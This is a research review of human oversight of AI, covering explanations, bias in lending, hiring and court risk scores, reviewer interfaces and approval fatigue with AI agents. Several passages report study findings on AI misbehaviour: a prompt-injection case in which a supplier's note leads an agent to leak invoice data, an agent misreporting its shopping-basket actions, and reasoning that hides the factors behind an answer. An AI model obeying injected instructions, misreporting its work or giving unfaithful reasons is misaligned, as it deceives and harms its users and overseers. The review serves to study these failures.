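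The effect on fairness depended on which words were highlighted. Without highlights, people mistook about 41 percent of the female professors for teachers but only 22 percent of the male ones. Highlighting job-related words widened this gap. Highlighting gendered words cut it from 19.3 percentage points to 9.7, but people still made about as many mistakes overall, because they had become more likely to call women professors and men teachers, whatever their real jobs.

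An organisation that only wants equal error rates might count this as a success, but it worked because the AI's mistakes happened to follow the stereotype people were correcting for. If a model had already wrongly favoured women, the same reaction would have made its errors less equal. The recommendations were also identical in both groups, so a company could make a system look fairer, and get fewer overrides, by choosing which words to highlight.

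Discrimination is even harder to see when a model uses a proxy, a feature such as a postcode that stands in for a protected one. A list of feature contributions can show "college: −8" without showing that nearly all of that college's students are women. In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) trained loan models to be biased against women and showed the models' predictions to 350 people. Some participants saw each applicant's gender, while others saw the applicant's college instead, which was sometimes a women's college. In each batch of ten applicants, the model predicted that 60 percent of the men and 40 percent of the women would repay on time.

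Explanations helped participants recognise the bias when they could see gender, but not when they could see only the college. In both groups, explanations led participants to approve fewer women, even when they had noticed the model was unfair. Some seem to have treated the model's weights as facts about the world, and justified a refusal by writing that the applicant had not gone to a good college.

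Goyal and colleagues then told participants about the bias and told one group which colleges were associated with women. Participants who had explanations and saw colleges now approved more women, but their accuracy fell by about one percentage point. Their decisions were not significantly more equal than those of people who had received neither explanations nor warnings, so the warnings mostly offset the harm from the explanations. A bank can give such a warning only if someone has already compared results across groups.

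In Kuhl and Bush's hiring study, participants played a hiring manager and chose between two candidates 60 times, first 20 times alone, then 20 with an AI assistant, then 20 alone again. Each profile had a photograph and scores for experience, education, references and soft skills. In 14 of every 20 pairs, a man competed with a woman. The assistant always recommended the man in these pairs for some participants and always the woman for others. Half the participants also saw a counterfactual, for example that the assistant would have recommended the other candidate if that person's education score had been higher.

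The 294 participants who remained after exclusions followed the advice about 70 percent of the time when candidates had similar qualifications, and counterfactuals made no significant difference. Only eight mentioned any systematic bias. The counterfactuals were also false, because the assistant chose by gender and a better education score would not have changed its choice. They always named something on which the losing candidate scored lower, so they were believable, and a participant could not have disproved them from one pair.

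In the last 20 choices, people who had seen no explanations leaned towards the gender the assistant had favoured, and those who had seen counterfactuals leaned towards the other gender. Kuhl and Bush suggest that the explanations provoked resistance, but it is odd that people would resist a bias that hardly any of them reported. The study also had only 130 participants, with 31 to 37 in each group, so it needs repeating. Even if the result holds, replacing a preference for men with one for women would not make hiring fair.

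### Models that people can read

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, thinks that organisations should use interpretable models instead of adding explanations to models nobody can read. People can follow an interpretable model directly, such as a short list of rules or a points system with a few entries.

Rudin argues that a separate explanation of a model must be wrong in some cases, because one that always matched the model could replace it. If it matches in 90 percent of cases, it misdescribes the other 10 percent, and the reviewer can't tell which those are. It may also reach the same results as the model in a different way. Rudin argues that ProPublica overlooked this in its work on COMPAS. Its journalists fitted a simple formula that included race to the scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race, although it may have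 used only age, criminal history and other factors correlated with race. Her objection doesn't affect the unequal error rates that Chouldechova confirmed.

Complicated models also cause practical problems. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information about each defendant. If clerks mistype 1 percent of them, about 73 percent of forms will contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99¹³⁰ ≈ 0.73). The score leaves out how serious the current charge is, so judges have to allow for that themselves, and Rudin suspects that many don't know it's left out. If the model were a short list of rules, they could see at once what was missing.

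Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth for data in tables with meaningful columns, which is what a bank has. A model with three rules about age and criminal history predicted reoffending as accurately as COMPAS. In her work forecasting failures in New York's electricity grid, the methods differed in performance by at most 1 percent, and being able to read the models helped her team find mistakes in the data. Lundberg and Lee start from the more common assumption that complicated models predict better, and Ribeiro and colleagues wanted a method that could explain any model partly because many of the best ones were not interpretable.

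Her case is weaker for software that takes text or images as input, such as CVs or X-rays, though she believes developers can make image models partly interpretable without losing accuracy. She also concedes that a company can hardly charge for each prediction from a three-rule model that anyone could copy. The experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues are evidence against the idea that a readable model helps reviewers catch errors. Amsterdam also had a readable model, but found its bias only by comparing results across the pilot.

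In lending, Rudin's argument still seems strong enough that the developer should have to show that a complicated model predicts better than an interpretable one before the bank uses it. With an interpretable model, the officer sees the actual reason for the model's output, and the applicant can check the arithmetic.

### A language model's stated reasoning

Language models can write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers call this reasoning faithful only if it reflects what produced the answer. A reviewer can read it easily, but it may sound sensible and still have little to do with how the model reached its answer.

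*Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes several tests. Researchers can ask a model for the answer without any reasoning. If the answer stays the same, the reasoning may have been unnecessary. They can insert a mistake into the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. They can also plant a hint in the question, such as a suggestion that a particular option is correct, and check whether a model that follows the hint mentions it.

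Models often fail the hint test. According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that models trained to reason at length acknowledged relying on a hint less than 20 percent of the time. These models are still more faithful than models without this training, and newer ones may do better. *Lie to Me* (2026) stresses that faithfulness also depends on the task and the structure of the reasoning, so a model that explains its answers to mathematics problems faithfully may still misstate its reasons for rejecting a CV.

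Reasoning tends to be more faithful when a model needs it to reach the answer, according to research reviewed in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026). In other cases, the model settles on an answer early and its later steps make no difference. A model can probably sort a routine CV without much reasoning, so its written reasons may be least reliable in the kind of decision that employers automate most. In the CV study by Karvonen and Marks, for example, Claude 4 Sonnet's reasoning never mentioned the demographic signals that changed its decisions.

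*Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) describes a test that suits this kind of decision. The test changes the factor that the model's explanation presents as decisive and checks whether the answer changes accordingly. If the explanation for refusing a loan was the applicant's debt, the bank could remove the debt from the application and run the model again. A second refusal would show that the stated reason was incomplete at best. Developers can also use such tests in training to reward models whose answers match their stated reasons.

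### What developers and auditors gain

Developers have got more out of explanations than reviewers have. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a model that sorted messages from online discussion groups by whether they were about Christianity or atheism. It classified 94 percent of test messages correctly, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either topic. "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training messages, and 99 percent of those were about atheism. The test messages had the same pattern, so the accuracy figure had not revealed the problem. Ribeiro and colleagues also cite a medical dataset in which the patient's ID number was strongly correlated with the diagnosis, a problem that a list of important features would expose immediately.

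A developer in this position doesn't need to know the right answer in any case, only that an ID number can't cause a disease. Developers can also look at hundreds of explanations without keeping applicants waiting, and one correction to the model improves every later decision.

Auditors can look for proxies in a similar way. *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (Sonna and Grastien, 2025) proposes a method that combines a formal explanation of a decision with background knowledge about how features relate to protected groups. It then compares people in different groups who have the same "aptitude", meaning underlying suitability for the loan or job, to identify features that act as unjustified proxies. So far the method has been shown only on examples from a German credit dataset, and somebody still has to decide what counts as equal aptitude.

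Auditors should not rely on explanations the company supplies. Schoeffer and colleagues cite several studies in which researchers designed explanations to hide a model's use of sensitive features. The rerun test that Kleinberg and colleagues describe is safer, as long as auditors can run the model on files they choose themselves.

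## Interface design for review

An explanation helps only if the reviewer examines it, and an officer with two minutes for each file may simply accept the recommendation. A bank can make this more or less likely by changing when the screen shows the score, what appears beside it, and how much work it takes to disagree.

### Making the reviewer think first

Cognitive forcing means adding a step that makes people think before they accept advice. The idea comes from medicine, where checklists and diagnostic time-outs interrupt snap judgements. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied it to AI in *To Trust or to Think* because they suspected that people rarely study each explanation and instead form a general impression of how competent the system is.

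The researchers showed 199 people photographs of meals. Participants had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and choose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the ingredient correctly in 75 percent of meals. In the simple designs, people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately, sometimes with its confidence level when that was low. In the three forcing designs, they either made their own choice before seeing the suggestion, clicked a button to see it, or waited 30 seconds for it.

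When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people followed it 64 percent of the time with the simple designs and 48 percent with forcing. They found the right ingredient in 8 percent of these cases with the simple designs and 27 percent with forcing. People without the AI found it in 49 percent, so forcing recovered less than half of the lost accuracy.

Accuracy over all the meals was 56 percent with the simple designs and 57 percent with forcing. These averages imply that when the AI was right, forcing lowered people's accuracy from roughly 72 percent to 67. If the same rates held for an AI that was right 95 percent of the time, forcing would lower overall accuracy from about 69 percent to 65. Forcing therefore suits systems that are often wrong, or decisions in which accepting a wrong output does far more harm than rejecting a right one.

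None of the three forcing designs was significantly better than the others. Participants found them more complex than the simple designs, and when the AI was wrong, they tended to do best with the designs they liked and trusted least. Buçinca and colleagues also split participants by "need for cognition", or how much a person enjoys demanding thought. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers from 2 to 11 percent in the group that enjoyed demanding thought more. The rise in the other group, from 3 to 6 percent, was not significant. When only finding the ingredient was counted, the two groups gained about equally. The group that enjoyed demanding thought more also liked forcing less than the simple designs, so if a bank lets officers switch it off, some of those who benefit most may do so.

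Later results are mixed. Answering first did not help in Schlicker and colleagues' heart-sound experiment, but people in Benk and Miller's word puzzles kept their usual standard of proof when they explored the evidence without a recommendation. *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024) applies the idea to generated text, and *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) applies it to an AI's plans for a writing task. The second paper warns that too much friction can overload people and make their work worse.

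Even if recording a judgement before seeing the score doesn't prevent mistakes, it also lets the bank learn what its officers would have decided alone. The bank can then measure whether the score improves their decisions.

### What the reviewer sees

Prosecutors in Yolo County, California, record a judgement before they see anything that reveals race. According to GCN (2021), a news site on government technology, software removes such details from the police report, and a deputy district attorney states how likely the office is to charge the case. The deputy then sees the full report, along with photographs, recordings and the suspect's criminal record, and must explain any change to the decision.

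Harvard Kennedy School's *Blind Charging* reports that the redaction software hides race almost as well as is theoretically possible. Since January 2025, California has required prosecutors to make a race-blind first evaluation of cases, according to *Justice without Sight?*, a law review article. Good redaction does not prove that charging has become fairer. Researchers have registered a randomised trial, *Blind Justice*, to study the effects.

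Redaction works less well when the rest of the file reveals the attribute. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) found that a model could still predict applicants' race and gender quite accurately after researchers removed names, pronouns, titles and colleges. A previous job, for example, may strongly suggest an applicant's gender. Hiding an attribute can also make discrimination harder to detect. In the loan experiment by Goyal and colleagues, explanations helped people recognise a model's bias against women only when they could see applicants' gender. A bank could hide gender from the officer who decides the case but give it to the team that compares results across groups.

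Showing the model's uncertainty is meant to direct reviewers' attention to doubtful cases. In the meal experiment, adding a note about the AI's confidence did not significantly improve results over an explanation alone. Reviewers also can't rely on such a note to reveal a false entry like the phantom debt, because a false entry doesn't necessarily lower the model's confidence.

To catch a mistake like that, the officer needs to see the source file beside the score. The best evidence for this comes from AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, such as reading documents and sending messages, and ask a person to approve some of them. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals of some invoices. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full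 invoice data into a file, which it then asks permission to send to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks harmless, so the user can discover the problem only by checking where the file came from.

The researchers gave 80 volunteers 12 such requests each, half of them unsafe, on one of four screens:

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
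|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Those details, the user's original instruction and a log of every step | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated in one place | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

People became somewhat more suspicious of all requests, but they also got better at telling unsafe ones from safe ones. Sensitivity (d′) works out to about 1.3 for the short description, 1.6 for the full log and 1.8 for the last screen. The difference between the last two screens could be due to chance, so the experiment provides stronger support for showing the evidence than for any particular way of arranging it. Unsafe requests are also much rarer in practice than in this test, and reviewers tend to miss more errors when errors are rare.

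### Approving and overriding

A screen can discourage overrides without forbidding them. If a bank officer has two minutes for each file, and accepting the system's recommendation takes one click while overriding it requires a three-minute form, each override's form takes up the time for one and a half other files. The bank's records would then show a high rate of agreement, partly because of the form.

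The remedy is to give both choices equally prominent buttons, preselect neither and ask for a short reason either way. At 15 seconds each, writing reasons for the 800 cases the bank reviews would take a little over three hours a week. The argument for this design is based more on reasoning about incentives than on experiments. Busy officers may soon paste in stock phrases, but if the reason has to name a fact from the file, such as the debt that decided the case, it is harder to give one without opening the file.

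Yolo County asks for a reason only when the deputy changes the decision, which makes sense because the deputy is departing from their own race-blind judgement. An employer that asked its staff for reasons only when they departed from the AI's output would make it easier to agree with the AI than to disagree.

### Showing totals

A reviewer can't see unequal treatment of groups in a single file, but the interface can show totals for each group. Suppose the bank's reviewers handle 800 recommended refusals a week, 400 from each of two groups, and overturn 40 in one group and 16 in the other. The interface would show override rates of 10 and 4 percent, a gap of more than three standard errors.

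The display cannot show what causes the gap. Reviewers may be more lenient with the first group, or the model may be making more mistakes about that group for them to correct. Someone has to reread a sample of files from both groups to find out. Showing approval rates before and after review also helps, because equal recommendations can still lead to unequal decisions, as in Kentucky's bail courts.

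*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) tested a related design by having participants decide parole cases alone, with an AI's recommendation, and with a recommendation plus information about whether the AI had low or high bias. As the title indicates, the information made decisions fairer, but the participants were not parole officials. Reviewers who know about a gap may also try to close it with whichever cases come next, much as participants did when Schoeffer and colleagues showed them gendered highlights. Totals are therefore most useful to someone who can order a recheck or have the model changed.

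### Oversight as a job

Better displays do little to help reviewers who are bored or unsure what their job is. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) ran workshops with 12 experienced graders from computer science and psychology, split into four groups. Participants had 20 minutes to check 82 exam answers that an AI had marked, or less than 15 seconds each.

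Most participants began by re-marking every answer and comparing their mark with the AI's. They found this slow and frustrating, and some felt bored or useless. One participant, who looked for students the AI might have failed unfairly, enjoyed the work more than the others did.

The groups then designed their own interfaces on paper. Two left out the accept and reject buttons for single answers and kept one button for finishing the whole task, because they did not want reviewers to slip back into marking. Another idea was to separate finding mistakes from fixing them. All four wanted to sort or group the answers, for example to bring up students just below the pass mark. Some added statistics on the marks so that reviewers could see how a change to the marking scheme affected everyone.

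Faas and colleagues connected these ideas with SMART, a model from organisational psychology in which good work is stimulating, lets people master their tasks, gives them autonomy, connects them with others and makes tolerable demands. From this they derived 12 points for designers to consider, such as varying the cases a reviewer sees and showing what difference their corrections made. Some of these points conflict. Reminding reviewers of the people affected can make the work more meaningful but also more stressful, and a friendly chatbot may make the work less lonely but also encourage reviewers to trust the AI too much.

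The workshops did not measure whether any of the designs would catch more errors. Removing the accept button also means an organisation can no longer tell from its records whether someone checked an answer or nobody opened it. Some participants chose the answers that were easiest or most fun to check, which would leave an organisation knowing least about the difficult ones.

### Agents that keep asking

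An AI agent may request approval dozens of times in a working session while its user has their own work to finish. This can lead to approval fatigue, the habit of clicking "approve" without reading. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approve 97 percent of permission prompts. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone does not prove carelessness. But the same users reject 39 percent of the plans the agent presents.

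Anthropic also had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers caught it. The rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers caught six that the check missed, so adding their review would have raised the share caught by about half a percentage point.

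Anthropic was promoting the automated check, and the testers had no code of their own to lose. The comparison also leaves out safe commands that the check would have blocked by mistake. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user hadn't asked for, compared with 2.4 percent of those with the automated check, though people may choose manual approval for riskier work. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

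Poor prompts contribute to the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that in 80 of them the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command without its effect on the user's files. For example, a request to run a script may look routine even though the script contains code the user has never seen.

More approval requests can make a system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a system that asks its reviewer for approval five times with one that asks hundreds of times. The second nominally has more oversight, but its reviewer is more likely to approve the one malicious action. Software that learns from past approvals could make this worse. Programmers interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure,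 so a system that counts those clicks as evidence of trust may request approval even less often for actions that matter.

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, calculated where a few checks would save the most time. If each step has a 90 percent chance of being right, a ten-step task has only a 35 percent chance of finishing without a mistake (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). The agent may have to redo many steps after a late check, while constant checks waste the user's time. Their method estimates the time people need to confirm, find and repair mistakes, and places the checks to minimize the expected total.

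In a test with 48 people and simulated agents, this cut the average time per task by 13.5 percent compared with a single check at the end, and 81 percent of participants preferred it. It reduced time by about 29 percent when the mistake came early but added 4.5 percent when the mistake came late. The method accounts only for time, so an organisation would still want a check before any irreversible step, such as a payment.

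Having a person review the agent's plan is another way to ask for approval less often. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that they set limits and planned with the agent before it acted. They also watched it work and reviewed the results. A plan is short enough to read, which may be one reason Claude Code's users reject so many plans. But an agent can depart from its plan, so someone still has to check what it did.

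*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of 12 people each. In one session, an agent logged that it had put three items in a shopping basket, and the participant believed it, although the basket contained two. The researchers then designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with this display, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right.

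### Whether oversight wears down the reviewer

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that problems in overseeing agents reinforce one another. An agent produces more material than its user can follow, and the user approves it with less and less attention. Because the agent does the work, the user also gets less practice in the skills needed to judge that work. If the developer treats approvals as a sign of success and trains the agent on them, the agent may learn to produce confident summaries that are easy to skim.

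They propose six groups of remedies:

| Remedy | Examples |
|---|---|
| Strategic friction | Record a view before seeing the agent's, or state what evidence would change it |
| Decision design | Let the agent act alone within set limits, and review related actions together |
| Behavioural monitoring | Check whether reviews get shorter while approval rates stay the same, or plant known errors |
| Training and exercises | Do the task regularly without AI, and learn to recognise one's own fatigue |
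| Workload and scheduling | Require breaks, rotate tasks and share long sessions |
| Role design | Choose reviewers who know the subject and gain nothing from approving, and drop targets that reward speed |

An organisation has to reduce the number of review requests before it adds questions that make people think, because a question that is useful before an important action becomes one more thing to click through if it appears 200 times a day. Monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge, and staff who know their employer times them may simply wait before they click. Changing roles costs more than changing a screen, but Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) likewise urges organisations to assign oversight only to people with the time, training, authority and expertise to intervene.

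One of the three objections that Mitchell and colleagues answer is that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while the task is still running. This is a good reason to expect more strain, but the evidence for lasting harm is thin. It includes self-reports and an early study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. The Anthropic experiment shows that attention declines within a session, but not that people permanently lose the skill. A break might restore their attention.

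Others expect better explanations and logs to solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that these are necessary, but point out that a tired reviewer may not read them and that no interface can remove an output target. The experiments with agents support both sides. Fuller evidence helped people reject unsafe requests in one experiment, while a clearer display mainly raised their confidence in another.

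The last objection is that oversight will become unnecessary as developers get better at making AI systems do what people want. Mitchell and colleagues reply that safety frameworks and regulations require oversight now, and that training on users' preferences cannot replace it because people often prefer fluent, agreeable answers to ones that make them think. Their claim that tired reviewers will train agents to be harder to oversee is still a hypothesis. They suggest testing it by tracking whether an agent's output becomes more confident and easier to skim as its user shows signs of fatigue.

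## Whether human review makes outcomes fairer

Whether human review makes an organisation's final decisions fairer depends on what they are compared with. Suppose the bank's model, acting alone, would approve women at 70 percent of the rate at which it approves men. That figure is 85 percent when loan officers decide without the model and 80 percent when they see its recommendations. Review narrows the model's gap, but the gap is still wider than it was before the bank bought the model. The same figures can therefore be used to defend or attack human oversight.

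A study has to measure all three arrangements to answer both questions. Few do, which is one reason the evidence seems inconsistent.

### Bankers and recruiters with a fair and an unfair AI

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a large experiment with lending and hiring professionals, reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. To get applicants whose later performance they could measure, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany to add up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes, to represent doing a job. The same people played a trust game to represent borrowing. Each received a loan of 100 units, which grew to 300, and decided how much to pay back.

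The researchers then trained two models for each task to predict who would be in the top 30 percent. The "generic" model used age, education, income, an interview score, gender and nationality. The "fair" model left out gender and nationality, because standard software for correcting bias had not given satisfactory results for both at the same time. Income could still act as a proxy for gender. Leaving out gender and nationality reduced accuracy from 92 to 85 percent for loans and from 91 to 85 percent for jobs. The researchers had no separate test data, so all four figures may be too high.

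Next, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair. About a third had no AI, a third had the fair AI and a third had the generic one. The AI graded every characteristic, so a screen might show two plus signs beside "male" and a minus sign beside "Italian", with an overall grade at the bottom. The researchers told participants that relying on the generic AI might lead them to discriminate, and that the fair one was designed to avoid this. Participants' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants performed.

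Participants followed both AIs about equally, so the warning had little apparent effect. They followed neither closely. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time, little better than chance. Most would have earned more by following either AI every time.

The AI's advice still changed whom professionals chose. Gaudeul and colleagues measured bias as the effect of gender or nationality on a choice after accounting for the other details on the screen. Professionals without AI favoured women and Germans. With the fair AI, the preference for women disappeared, but the nationality bias remained. The generic AI strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans, and professionals who used it discriminated against women and Italians.

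Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that human oversight did not prevent discrimination by the generic AI, and their results support this. But they did not compare participants' choices with those the AI would have made alone. Participants followed the AI so loosely that their choices probably favoured men less than its own would have, which would mean that review reduced the effect of the AI's bias without removing it.

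Participants had also stated beforehand which kinds of applicant they preferred, and both Germans and Italians tended to prefer their own nationality. These preferences influenced their choices about as much with either AI as without one. This somewhat eases the worry that a prejudiced reviewer could use a fair AI's grades as a baseline to discriminate more precisely, but it also means that the fair AI did not restrain prejudiced reviewers.

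In follow-up interviews, 13 of the professionals said they wanted clearer guidance on when to override, and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well. They saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) therefore recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. The proposal is sensible, but the experiment did not test it, because participants received no such feedback.

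### Recruiters at a Danish job portal

The best evidence that review can narrow a gap comes from Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. Its recruiters search more than 180,000 CVs for people who might suit a vacancy and usually contact 15 to 25 candidates. Since 2023, software has first shown the recruiters a list of 100 recommended candidates, which they can use or skip. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, analysed 58,765 jobs that recruiters handled between April 2023 and July 2025.

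They used a measure called conditional demographic parity, which compares how often women and men are selected from a given pool of candidates:

ratio = P(Ŷ = 1 | woman, Q) / P(Ŷ = 1 | man, Q)

Here Ŷ = 1 means that the software recommends a candidate or a recruiter contacts them, and Q is the pool. If recruiters contact 8 of every 1,000 women in the pool and 10 of every 1,000 men, the ratio is 0.8. A ratio of 1 means parity. American employment regulators use 0.8 as a rough lower limit, but it does not have that status in Denmark.

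| Who made the selection | Ratio of women's selection rate to men's |
|---|---|
| The AI alone (its top candidates) | 0.699 |
| Recruiters who skipped the AI's list | 0.813 |
| Recruiters who consulted the list, all contacts | 0.854 |
| Their contacts from the list itself | 0.791 |
| Their contacts from their own later searches | 0.876 |

For the first row, the researchers took as many names from the top of the AI's list as recruiters had contacted for that job. Women were under-represented throughout, but recruiters who used the list came closest to parity. Kaya and Bogers conclude that people and AI together are fairer than either alone.

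The evidence that the AI made recruiters fairer is much weaker than the evidence for the other half of that claim, because recruiters chose when to consult the AI, often according to the job's industry and how hard it seemed. The jobs where they consulted its list may therefore differ from the jobs where they didn't. The AI's top candidates had a ratio of 0.710 on the jobs where recruiters consulted the list and 0.699 across all jobs, so the ratio must have been roughly 0.68 on the jobs where recruiters skipped it. That gap of about 0.03 is most of the 0.041 difference between recruiters with the list and recruiters without it. (The paper's text gives this difference as 0.063, which does not match its own averages.) The AI may have made the recruiters fairer, but differences between the jobs could account for much of the improvement.

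The comparison relevant to human review avoids this problem because it can use the same jobs. Where recruiters consulted the list, the ratio rose from 0.710 for the AI's top candidates to 0.791 for the people they contacted from the list, and to 0.854 after they added their own candidates.

What the recruiters were correcting is less clear. The pool for these figures was every CV available online that month, so the measure is ordinary demographic parity, although the word "conditional" suggests a comparison between equally qualified women and men. The measure can't show whether a search for an electrician returns mostly men because the search is biased or because most electricians are men.

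Kaya and Bogers also calculated ratios within occupational categories, and the results were more mixed. In executive management, where three-quarters of the CVs belonged to men, recruiters contacted women at 1.39 times the rate of men. In childcare, where most of the CVs belonged to women, the ratio was 0.73. Women were over-represented in 13 of the 87 categories. These figures still do not compare people with the same qualifications.

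Recruiters also narrowed the gap without being told anyone's gender. Jobindex hides names, photographs and dates of birth, and has not asked new job seekers for their gender since September 2021. The researchers inferred gender from first names where necessary. They suggest that the AI may have learned its bias from years when recruiters could still see names and photographs. Recruiters might have guessed candidates' gender from the rest of their CVs and tried to balance the list, but nobody has tested whether they did.

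Closer reading might also help. Among recruiters who skipped the AI, the ratio was 0.687 for the CVs they saw in their search results, 0.693 for those they opened and 0.813 for the people they contacted. Kaya and Bogers attribute the rise to greater scrutiny. Alternatively, the search engine may rank women's CVs too low because they use different keywords, so women look better once somebody reads the whole CV. In that case, an employer could fix the search engine instead of giving recruiters more time.

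Fairer shortlists showed little sign of being worse. Candidates replied positively more often when the ratio was higher, but the relationship was almost negligible. Jobindex doesn't know whom the employers hired, so the study could not measure whether hiring was fair. Kaya works for Jobindex, which has an interest in showing that its process is fair, but the paper also includes the poor results of the company's own software.

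### When reviewers copy the AI's bias

An American experiment on hiring found almost the opposite. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues asked 528 people from an online panel to screen CVs for 16 occupations, half of them high-status and half low-status. Participants had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three candidates to interview. Four candidates were qualified, two of them white and two Black, Asian or Hispanic. The CVs signalled race and ethnicity through names and membership of student or cultural societies. The researchers discarded any trial in which a participant chose the fifth candidate, who was plainly unqualified.

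Because participants had to choose three people, they had to favour one group. The researchers simulated the AI's advice so that they could control its bias. They set the moderate level by running CVs through three real language models and measuring how often these preferred white candidates, and they also tested the same bias in reverse. These are the results for high-status jobs:

| The AI's advice | How often the AI favoured white candidates | How often participants did |
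|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 49% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias for white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Extreme bias for white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias for non-white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Extreme bias for non-white candidates | 0% | 9% |

People who decided alone treated the groups equally, so the AI introduced the bias. When the AI's bias was moderate, a level based on real models, human review did not reduce the bias. Even when the AI always favoured one group, participants corrected for only about a tenth of its choices. The AI's advice could still sway people who called it poor or unimportant.

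The study's design made it easy for participants to copy the advice. The researchers had used separate raters to make sure the four qualified candidates were about equally good, so participants had little reason to prefer one over another, and the advice could sway their choice. They also got the same pay whatever they chose. A reviewer reading an ordinary pile of CVs might find a strong reason to disagree with the advice. But the result also matters for real shortlists, because employers often have to choose between candidates who are hard to tell apart.

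As a possible remedy, Wilson and colleagues had some participants first take an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people link ideas, in this case race and social status. Employers use similar tests in unconscious bias training. Taking the test first seemed to raise the selection of candidates who did not fit the stereotype for the job by about 13 percent. But none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant, so the evidence is too weak for employers to rely on yet.

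The professionals in the Commission's experiment followed their AI far less closely. They had money at stake, were warned about bias, and judged applicants who differed in several visible ways. Any of these conditions, or the professionals' experience, might explain the difference.

### Risk scores in American courts

Public agencies have long used advisory scores. The longest record comes from American courts, where judges see an estimate of the risk that a defendant will reoffend or miss a court date before deciding for themselves. Most of these tools are simple points systems, and their effects depend on the judge.

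Virginia introduced a risk assessment tool for sentencing in 2003, partly to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review the results in *Man and Machine*, drawing on a study by Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac. Judges often departed from the tool's recommendations, and their departures were linked to the offender's age, marital status, employment and race. The first three were associated with more lenient sentences, while Black offenders got longer ones. The tool's influence also declined over time, which would be unexpected if judges were developing automation bias.

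Stevenson and Doleac estimated that if judges had followed every recommendation, sentences would have been shorter and fewer people would have gone to prison, but reoffending would have risen slightly. The estimate assumes that people the judges imprisoned would have behaved like those they released with the same score. It could be wrong if judges noticed signs of danger that the score left out.

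Kentucky has used pretrial risk scores since 1976. In June 2011 it began requiring judges to consider the score, and recommended that they set no money bail for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. According to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides?*, these were defendants with 13 points or fewer out of 24. The recommendation was immediate release without payment for 90 percent of defendants, but the share released this way rose only slightly, to 35 percent, and then began to fall back. A brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) found that reforms in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on incarceration, and that judges varied enormously in how closely they followed the tools.

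The figures on Kentucky's release rate come from a study by Stevenson. *Disparate Interactions* (Green and Chen, 2019) summarises that study as finding no effect on racial disparities, which seems to contradict Narayanan's example of white defendants in Kentucky gaining more from a risk tool. Both could be true if judges with mostly white defendants became more lenient toward Black and white defendants alike. The gap would then grow across the state without growing in any one courtroom.

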